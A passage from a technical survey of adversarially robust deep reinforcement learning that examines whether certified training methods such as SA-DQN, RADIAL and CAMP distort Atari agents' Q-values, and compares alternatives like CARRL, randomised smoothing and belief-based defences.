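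Oikarinen and colleagues ran essentially this test in 2021 on an SA-DQN agent and a RADIAL agent. For an episode of Freeway, they plotted the Q-value minus the discounted reward collected over the rest of the episode. SA-DQN's values were consistently too high and more biased than RADIAL's. They attributed this to SA-DQN's required margin of 1.

In Freeway, the required margin of 1 is much larger than most of the real differences between actions. An agent that crosses once every 60 decisions has a discounted return of about 1.2 just after a crossing and 2.2 as it completes the next one. Waiting one step when no car is near delays all later rewards by one step, which lowers the return by 1%, or 0.01 to 0.02. The margin is more than 40 times that difference. Because the true values are only 1 to 2, the network can hardly create such a gap without making some values badly wrong. RADIAL's margin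 for this choice would be only about 0.01.

The evidence from Freeway covers a single episode and comes from researchers who were arguing for their own method over SA-DQN. The episode is probably typical, though, because SA-DQN scored exactly 30 in every game of their main test. It also hardly matters which return the Q-values are compared with. Every action in that test had a certificate, so an attack of one grey level wouldn't have lowered the agent's return. A better player would earn more, but the standard agent's play suggests that this difference accounts for only about 0.2 of any excess.

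The plot has no standard agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of SA-DQN's bias comes from the penalty. But it shows that two certified agents can differ in how much they overestimate, which is a reason not to treat certified training as a single cause. Oikarinen and colleagues go further and say their method, RADIAL, doesn't bias the Q-values. But Korkmaz says in the supplement to her 2026 paper that RADIAL overestimates too.

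These findings can be partly reconciled. If a standard agent's values were too high by 0.1, RADIAL's by 0.3 and SA-DQN's by 1.0, RADIAL's values would look accurate compared with SA-DQN's but inflated compared with the standard agent's. Checking this would require running the return test on all three agents, and no one appears to have published that comparison for any game.

### Why a small Bellman error is not enough

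A low TD loss is unreliable evidence that a certified agent's values are accurate. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) uses propositions, toy examples and benchmark experiments to show that the Bellman error, the gap between a value and its target, is a poor indicator of the distance from the true value. The relationship is weak even when the calculation covers every state and action, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel.

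A general rise in the values produces this kind of cancellation. Suppose every Q-value is 10 too high and γ is 0.99. The next state's value is also 10 too high, which raises the target by 9.9, so the Bellman error is only 0.1. Suppose another agent's values alternate between 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low at each step. When a value is 0.5 too high, its target is 0.495 too low, so the Bellman error is 0.995. The second agent's Bellman error is about ten times as large as the first's, even though the errors in its Q-values are one-twentieth the size.

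A lower TD loss can therefore accompany worse overestimation. Li and colleagues' theory limits the error to e/(1 − γ), and a uniform overestimate reaches that limit.

The paper's other objection is that when data are limited, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. Suppose the data contain three steps in a row, all with a reward of 0, and nothing about what happens after the third. If the network gives the final state a value of 50, it can give the three earlier states values of about 49.5, 49.0 and 48.5, with zero Bellman error on every recorded step. The true values might all be 0. Replacing 50 with any other number would work equally well.

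A DQN's replay memory usually contains the steps that follow, so a whole chain seldom goes unchecked like this, but the value of a single action still can. The target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, which may belong to an action the agent has hardly ever tried there. Until the agent tries it, there is no recorded reward to check the estimate against. The return test doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the network's values with rewards, not with the network's other estimates.

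### Wide action gaps and high values

Korkmaz sees her results as a warning about widening the action gap, which earlier researchers had recommended. A wide gap is appealing because it makes errors in the Q-values less likely to change which action the agent chooses. If every Q-value is within δ of the truth, the agent can choose wrongly only in states where the true gap is less than 2δ, and each wrong choice loses less than 2δ. If small gaps of every size are equally common, halving δ halves both the number of states at risk and the most the agent can lose in each, so the possible loss falls to a quarter. Farahmand analysed this effect in 2011, and it helps explain why agents with inaccurate values can still play well.

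The true gaps are a property of the game, but a training method can widen the learned ones. Bellemare and colleagues did this by lowering the values of inferior actions, which should also reduce overestimation. Suppose the estimates for two actions have independent errors, spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the actions' true values are equal, the higher estimate is too high by 0.33 on average. If one action's true value is 1 lower, the higher estimate exceeds the better action's true value by only 0.04 on average. If it is 2 lower, this excess disappears because the worse action's estimate can never exceed the better one's.

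On this reasoning, certified agents with wide gaps should have lower values than standard agents. But the effect depends on how training widens the gap. Raising the best action's value also raises the targets for earlier states, while lowering the second-best value leaves those targets unchanged. SA-DQN's penalty does both, so it can produce both a wide gap and high values. Wide gaps may well reduce bias for methods that only lower the values of inferior actions.

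Lowering the values of inferior actions can change their order if a method lowers some more than others, so Korkmaz wants the gap between the best action and the rest to stop widening before that happens. In the earlier paddle example, the true values were 10 for left, 9 for staying put and 4 for right. If training lowers only the value of staying put, it falls below the value of moving right once the gap between left and staying put exceeds 6.

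This limit isn't really on the width of the gap, though. In an exact calculation, advantage learning can widen the gap to any size without changing the order of the actions. In Korkmaz's three-action problem, the solution that keeps the order has a slightly wider gap than the one that breaks it (0.83 versus 0.825). A limit on the gap would also be hard to apply, since the true order of the actions isn't known during training.

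Korkmaz illustrates the learned gaps by plotting normalised Q-values of the best, second-best and worst actions for a standard agent and a certified one. Normalising makes the spacing between actions easier to compare, because the two agents' raw values may be on different scales. But normalised values can't show whether an agent overestimates. If one agent's values are 10, 9 and 4 and another's are 20, 18 and 8, dividing by the best value gives 1, 0.9 and 0.4 for both.

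The plots also can't show whether an agent ranks its actions in the wrong order. "Second-best" and "worst" refer to the agent's own ranking, so the second-best line is above the worst one by definition, even if the ranking is completely wrong. Her claim that the certified agents have passed the limit therefore depends on the tests that force agents to take their lower-ranked actions.

### Where the worst case enters

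Preparing an agent for attacks can raise its values, even though an agent that expects an adversary to interfere should expect less reward. Whether its values fall depends on which part of the training calculation contains the worst case.

Adding an adversary to the Q-learning target lowers the learned values. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, do this solely to reduce overestimation. They add a "dummy" opponent, which turns learning into a zero-sum game, and prove that the resulting algorithm converges. Their framework includes an existing method, maxmin Q-learning, which keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. Suppose three actions are all worth 5.0, and two sets of estimates for them are 5.6, 5.0 and 4.4, and 4.8, 5.1 and 5.3. The highest value in the first set is 5.6, but taking the lower estimate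 for each action gives 4.8, 5.0 and 4.4, and the highest of these is 5.0. The dummy opponent doesn't alter the images the agent sees, so the lower values here don't bring robustness to perturbed images.

WocaR's target also contains a minimum, and this one does represent an attack on the agent's observations. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step when undisturbed, and an attack can reduce this to 0.9 by changing its action, with no other effect. With γ = 0.99, the undisturbed return is 100 and the worst-case return is 90. If the bounds are tight enough to prove that no perturbation can change the agent's actions, the worst-case value is also 100. Worst-case training therefore lowers the estimates least for the best-protected agents.

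But these lower values belong to WocaR's worst-attack critic, which is a separate network from the Q-network that chooses actions. Liang and colleagues distinguish the critic's "worst-attack" values from the "natural" values that describe undisturbed play. Low values in the critic don't imply low values in the Q-network. Korkmaz's experiments don't include WocaR, and the comparison of the critic's values with actual rewards used simulated robots, so we don't yet know whether WocaR's Atari agents overestimate.

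The loss CAR-DQN uses in practice does not specifically push Q-values down, because it has the ordinary target and treats errors above and below that target alike. CAR-DQN's theoretical update also contains a minimum, but the update leaves Q\* unchanged under Li and colleagues' assumption.

CAR-DQN's weighting of the samples could push its Q-values up. Suppose a shot brings a reward of 1 in a tenth of cases and otherwise nothing, and the agent can't tell from the screen which will happen. Leaving aside perturbations and later rewards, the accurate value is 0.1. At that value, a hit produces an error of 0.9 and a miss an error of 0.1, so CAR-DQN gives the hits extra weight. If the weights depend on the Huber loss and λ is 1, the estimate settles at about 0.14, almost 40% too high. Rare negative rewards would make the estimate too low. The weighting might help to explain the high values that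 Korkmaz reports for CAR-DQN, which her theorem about the SA-DQN penalty can't explain, but nobody has tested this on trained agents.

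## Can an agent be made robust without reshaping its Q-values?

An agent can gain some robustness while keeping the Q-values that ordinary training gave it. It can use those values more cautiously, or act on a majority vote over noisy copies of its input. These methods lower the agent's score, require extra computation, or guarantee robustness only against very small perturbations. Other methods still change what the agent learns, either by giving it a belief about the true state or by restraining the attacker it trains against.

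### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained network alone and change the rule that turns its Q-values into an action. Their method, CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), relies on the fact that the true state must lie within ε of what the agent observes. A program computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that ε-ball, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. If the bounds were exact, the rule would be:

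action = argmax over a of [ min over s in the ball around the observation of Q(s, a) ]

In one of their simulated tasks, a vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. It earns 1 for arriving and −0.25 for a collision. Suppose the pedestrian could be where the vehicle sees it or slightly to the left, and the network gives these invented Q-values:

| Action | Pedestrian where it appears | Pedestrian further left | Lowest value |
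|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Swerve | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A standard agent trusts its observation and drives straight on, because 0.95 is more than 0.70. CARRL compares 0.10 with 0.60 and swerves.

CARRL also certifies a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action in the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value, here 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The actual loss is at most 0.25, which occurs if the pedestrian is where it appears. Unlike the certificates for SA-DQN and RADIAL, this one doesn't guarantee that the agent's action stays the same under attack. It covers only one decision, so losses can add up if an attack continues. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.35 at every step would come to 35, although no return in this task exceeds 1.

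Everett and colleagues assume that the network has learned Q\* exactly. An equal error in every Q-value wouldn't change which action CARRL selects, but a wrong ranking of the actions could, because CARRL often selects an action that the network ranks second or lower at the observed input. CARRL therefore depends on an accurate ranking of the actions below the top one, and according to Korkmaz, certified training destroys that ranking.

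On Atari, standard agents probably rank their inferior actions better than certified agents do, but the bounds on their Q-values are so loose that CARRL's choice might depend more on how tight each action's bound is than on how safe the action is. A certified network would give tighter bounds but perhaps a worse ranking.

The rule works well on small networks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, an attack reduced a standard agent's score from 200 to 105. CARRL restored it to 200. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. In the pedestrian task, bounds that were tighter but slower to compute led to the same action as CARRL's bounds more than 99% of the time when ε was below 0.1.

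Setting ε too high makes the agent overcautious. In one run of the pedestrian task with a large ε, the vehicle drove away and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute such failures partly to cautious actions that lead the agent into states unlike those it trained on, where its Q-values are unreliable.

CARRL was also tested on Pong, against an attack that moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL evaluated the network for every position the ball might really have had, so it didn't need bounds. Scores were highest when the agent allowed for about as much displacement as the attacker used. Moving the ball changes a few pixels by a large amount, so this attack lies outside the ε-balls used in certified training. However, the defence relied on its designers knowing what kind of change to expect.

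### Voting over noisy copies of the screen

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs. If an attacker shifts the input by a distance that is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies have almost the same distribution as before, so the combined output can change only slightly. Because this holds for any network, the method does not need to pass bounds through the network's layers.

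Suppose each noisy copy "votes" for the action that the network ranks highest, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. No perturbation shorter than the following radius can change the winner:

radius = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.128.

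This radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A radius of 0.128 covers a change of 32 grey levels in a single pixel but only about 0.4 of a level in every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame. SA-DQN's certificates cover a change of one level in every pixel, which is a distance of 0.33.

CROP (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages the Q-values instead of counting votes. Its radius depends on the difference between the two highest averages relative to the range of Q-values the network can produce. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with averages of 3 and −3. With σ = 0.1 and 100 noisy copies, the radius is 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if it is −10 to 10. CROP estimates the range from sampled games, so if the network can produce more extreme values elsewhere, the radius is too large and the certificate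 may be wrong.

Counting votes avoids this problem, but the vote shares aren't estimates of return. In the earlier paddle example, if left ranks first on every noisy copy, the shares are 100%, 0% and 0%, which don't show how the two inferior actions compare. The underlying network still has that information, but the vote doesn't use it.

### Guaranteeing the score of a whole game

Smoothing can also give a lower bound on the return. A tester adds fresh noise to every frame, plays many games without an attack, and records the scores. If the agent reaches some score in a share p of these games, then under any attack of total length τ it reaches that score in at least this share:

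Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ )

Suppose the agent wins 97.7% of its noisy games, which corresponds to two standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. An attack of total length σ can reduce its win rate to 84.1% at worst, an attack of length 2σ to 50%, and an attack of length 3σ to 15.9%. Repeating the calculation for every possible score gives a lower bound on the average score.

Proving this was harder than for a single image, because an attacker can see how the game develops before choosing the next perturbation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues solved this by showing that the worst attacker can be converted into one that uses its whole perturbation budget at the first step. CROP provides a similar bound and computes a second by searching through the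 action changes that a perturbation could cause.

These guarantees apply to the distribution of games, not just to the episodes tested, which is an advantage over SA-DQN's certificates. But they hold only with a chosen level of confidence, and they cover only tiny perturbations. The largest that Sun and colleagues consider for Atari has a length of 0.005 in each frame, slightly more than changing one pixel by one grey level (0.0039). Over 2,500 frames, this gives a total length of 0.25, because lengths combine as the square root of the sum of squares. An attacker could also use the whole 0.25 on one frame, but that is still too little to change every pixel by one grey level, which would take 0.33.

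### Training agents to cope with noise

Smoothing an agent that has never trained with noise ruins its play. With noise of σ = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR agents lost every point in Pong even without an attack. In Freeway, these agents and a standard agent all scored 22.2 with the same spread, perhaps because the noise reduced them all to the same simple behaviour, such as always moving up.

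Sun and colleagues therefore put a second network, a denoiser, in front of the Q-network. Their method, S-DQN (smoothed DQN), keeps the Q-network fixed and trains only the denoiser. The loss combines the squared difference between the cleaned image and the original with a TD loss, which compares the Q-value of the cleaned image with the usual target, computed from the undisturbed next state. During play, the agent cleans 100 noisy copies of each frame and chooses its action by vote.

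The next table shows scores averaged over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, scaled so that 1 is the standard agent's score without an attack. The attacks on the smoothed agents account for the noise. Each result under attack comes from only five episodes per game.

| Agent | No attack | About 2.6 grey levels | About 7.7 grey levels | About 12.8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
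| Standard, smoothed without training | 0.424 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S-DQN with a standard Q-network | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.601 | 0.377 |
| SA-DQN | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| WocaR | 0.865 | 0.617 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| RADIAL | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.337 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL, smoothed without training | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.264 | 0.240 |
| S-DQN with a RADIAL Q-network | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.735 |

An agent can gain robustness without a penalty on its Q-values. With a standard Q-network, S-DQN loses about 1% of the score in undisturbed play and keeps most of the score under the weakest attack, although RADIAL does better against that attack. The comparison under stronger attacks may favour S-DQN, because certified agents usually train with perturbations of only one grey level.

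Measured robustness also depends on the type of attack. In RoadRunner, S-DQN with a standard Q-network scored 17,740 under ordinary PGD at the highest attack strength, but 0 under a version of PGD that accounts for the smoothing noise. In Freeway, the two scores were 32.0 and 6.6. Earlier tests of smoothed agents with ordinary PGD may therefore have overstated their robustness.

The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. Sun and colleagues subtract a safety margin from the winner's vote share to allow for chance, so even a unanimous vote of 100 copies counts as only 88%. The radius therefore can't exceed about 0.116 with σ = 0.1, or 0.058 with σ = 0.05. S-DQN with a RADIAL network nearly reaches these limits, with 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. With σ = 0.1, certifying a decision against a change of one grey level in every pixel of a frame would take about 6 million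 unanimous copies under their formula, or about 6,000 with an exact binomial calculation.

S-DQN's lower bounds on the score are much higher than those of agents smoothed without training. For the largest perturbation, S-DQN with a standard network has a bound of 14 in Pong and 28 in Freeway, compared with −21 and 19 for the best agent smoothed without training. The RoadRunner bound of 18,001 is less reliable. The noise level σ there is only 0.05, so the total perturbation is 5σ. The agent would have to reach a given score in all but about one in 3.5 million unattacked games to guarantee even a 50% chance of reaching it under attack. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 games, too few to establish this.

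### Widening the gap in a second network

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, also train agents for smoothing, but they do so by reshaping a network's outputs. CAMP, short for "certified-radius-maximizing policy", uses a robustness loss that favours a wide gap between the two highest Q-values on noisy input. They found that adding this loss to the TD loss "leads to overestimation of Q-values". This finding, from a separate group using a different penalty, agrees with Korkmaz's claim. However, the paper's main experiments measure returns, action gaps and training time, not how far the values exceed the returns.

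Their solution uses two networks, much like RS-DQN, the teacher-and-student method of Fischer and colleagues. A reference network learns ordinary Q-values from noisy observations with the TD loss alone. A primary network learns to imitate the reference network's preferences, and only the primary network receives the robustness loss:

robustness loss = λ · max(0, η − gap)

Here λ is the weight of the loss, and the gap is the difference between the primary network's two highest values. Wang and colleagues set η to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current training sample. This target is hard to meet because no gap in the sample can be larger than η, and widening the gaps can raise η.

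The imitation loss compares only the relative preferences of the two networks. Adding 100 to all the primary network's values would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't keep the level of the values correct. It also does little to stop the gap from widening. With two actions, the imitation loss opposes a wider gap with a gradient of less than 0.5, while the robustness loss favors one with a gradient of λ, which was between 0.5 and 16 in the Cartpole tests. In an exact calculation, the gap would therefore keep growing until it reached η. The primary network's outputs are scores for choosing actions, and forecasts of the return should come from the reference network.

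CAMP raised the guaranteed average return in all five test environments and doubled it in one version of Cartpole. The gains in Atari were smaller. When both methods trained without noise, CAMP scored 0.91 against the baseline's 0.90 in a one-round version of Pong, and both scored 4.00 in a hard version of Freeway. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in both games.

The Atari guarantees again cover only very small perturbations. Wang and colleagues measure the attacker's budget as an ℓ2 norm, in grey levels, over a whole game. CAMP's advantage in Freeway is clearest for budgets between about 38 and 102, and changing every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by one level uses 84.

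Over 10,000 games of Cartpole, the narrowest gap between the two actions' Q-values was 0 for the baseline agents and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CAMP is more robust, but its agent still meets states in which the two values are almost equal, and the gap matters most in those states.

Li, Panda and Xiang changed the training objective instead of adding a gap penalty. Their September 2026 paper extends certified bounds from the average return to a measure that penalises variation:

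risk-adjusted return = (1/β) · log of the average of exp(β · return)

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse. For example, if the return is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the average is 50, but the risk-adjusted return with β = −0.01 is about 38. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified lower bounds, including those on the ordinary average return, especially when the attacker had a large budget. Too much risk aversion made the agents overcautious and lowered the bounds again.

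In this example, a Q-value of 38 would accurately forecast the risk-adjusted return but would be 12 below the average return. Risk-averse training therefore reshapes the Q-values by design, and a test for overestimation would have to compare them with the risk-adjusted return.

### Inferring the true state

CARRL chooses actions based on the worst state in the ε-ball, however unlikely that state is. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) argues that this makes agents too cautious, while penalties such as RADIAL's leave them vulnerable whenever an attack succeeds. It proposes that the agent keep a belief, which is a probability for each state that could have produced its observation.

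In the pedestrian example, suppose earlier observations give a 70% probability that the pedestrian is where they now appear to be and a 30% probability that they are further left. When the pedestrian is further left, an attacker would make them appear in the first position half of the time. The total probability of this observation is then 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the probability that it is correct is 0.70/0.85, or about 82%. Driving straight on has an expected value of 0.80 and swerving 0.68, so an agent that maximises expected value drives on. It would swerve if the probability that the observation is correct fell below two-thirds.

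The adversarial counterfactual error is the difference between two values of the same policy:

error = V(o) − U(b)

V(o) is the expected return if the observation o is correct and there is no attacker. U(b) is the expected return under attack, given the belief b. "Counterfactual" here refers to what would have happened without the attack, whereas Korkmaz uses it for actions the agent doesn't choose. The error is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 for driving straight on and 0.70 − 0.68, or about 0.02, for swerving.

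Belaire and colleagues minimise the error while maximising the return without an attack, because a policy that earns nothing with or without an attack also has an error of zero. If the objective were V minus a weight times the error, the agent in the example would swerve once the weight exceeded about 1.9.

An exact belief requires a model of the game and the attacker, which a DQN doesn't have. Belaire and colleagues replace the error with a cumulative version, δ, that adds up differences in reward:

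δ(o, b) = r(o, a) − r(b, a) + γ · the average of δ(o′, b′)

The first term is the reward for action a if the observation is correct, and the second is its average reward under the belief. They prove that δ differs from the true error by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ is an upper bound on how much the attack changes the probabilities of what the agent sees next. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 100, which makes the bound 9,900Ξ. The true error can't exceed 100, so this bound is informative only when Ξ is below about 0.01.

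Belaire and colleagues adapted the method to DQN and PPO and compared it with RADIAL, WocaR and other defences in Atari, simulated robots and a driving task. They report that it significantly outperformed the leading methods under attacks including PGD and the learned attacker PA-AD. The theorem concerns the difference in return and doesn't certify that any action will stay the same. Because their objective includes the error, it can change which policy the agent learns, so the method doesn't leave the Q-values as ordinary training would.

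### Limiting the attacker during training

Training against an attacker fails if the attacker makes the task impossible. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker hides the agent's position there, training cannot help. Elsewhere, the same attack might be harmless. Their method therefore varies the strength of the attack from state to state so that a good return always remains possible.

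An attack is α-reward-preserving if the best policy against it satisfies this condition for every state and action:

Q under this attack ≥ Q under the worst attack + α · (Q without attack − Q under the worst attack)

If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 requires that a return of at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44 remain achievable. The agent is therefore guaranteed the worst-case return plus 30% of the difference between the two returns, not 30% of the original return.

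This limit can preserve the order of the Q-values. Schott and colleagues prove that the strongest permitted attack keeps all actions in their original order if the worst attack would reduce every action in every state to the same minimum value. In the paddle example, with a minimum of 0 and α = 0.5, the values 10, 9 and 4 become 5, 4.5 and 2 if the attack reaches its limit for each action. An agent that learned these values would rank its inferior actions correctly, but its values would be half the undisturbed returns. The condition is extreme because the attacker must be able to make every action equally bad.

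When the worst attack harms some actions more than others, the ranking of the actions can change, which is sometimes desirable. Ignoring a correction term, the agent switches to a safer action when the value it gains in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the value it loses without an attack. Suppose the pedestrian table gives each action's value without an attack and under the worst one. Swerving loses 0.25 without an attack and gains 0.50 in the worst case, so the agent swerves if α is below two-thirds. The threshold is the same as in the belief example because α weights the case without an attack just as the belief weights a correct observation.

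The method takes the direction of the attack from a gradient and chooses its strength using a learned critic, which estimates the value of an action at different attack strengths. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α made agents more robust than training with fixed or random strengths did, without reducing their performance when they weren't attacked. The method doesn't provide certificates, and it depends on the critic being accurate. If the critic overestimates the return still possible under a strong attack, the chosen attack will be too strong.

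### Has anyone checked the Q-values?

No one appears to have compared the Q-values of agents trained with any of these methods to the returns the agents then received, or tested how the agents rank inferior actions. CAMP comes closest because it reports overestimation, but only in the version that Wang and colleagues rejected.

CARRL and S-DQN don't change the original network's weights, so they can't make its values worse or correct a standard agent's usual overestimation. S-DQN might add an error of its own, because part of its denoiser's loss favors images that produce the right Q-value rather than images that match the original. The network's values for cleaned images could therefore differ from its values for the true screen.

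The most robust S-DQN agent in the table is built on a RADIAL network, so it keeps whatever changes RADIAL's penalty made to the Q-values. The version with a standard network avoids that penalty, but under an attack of about 7.7 grey levels it scores 0.601, compared with 0.830 for the RADIAL version.
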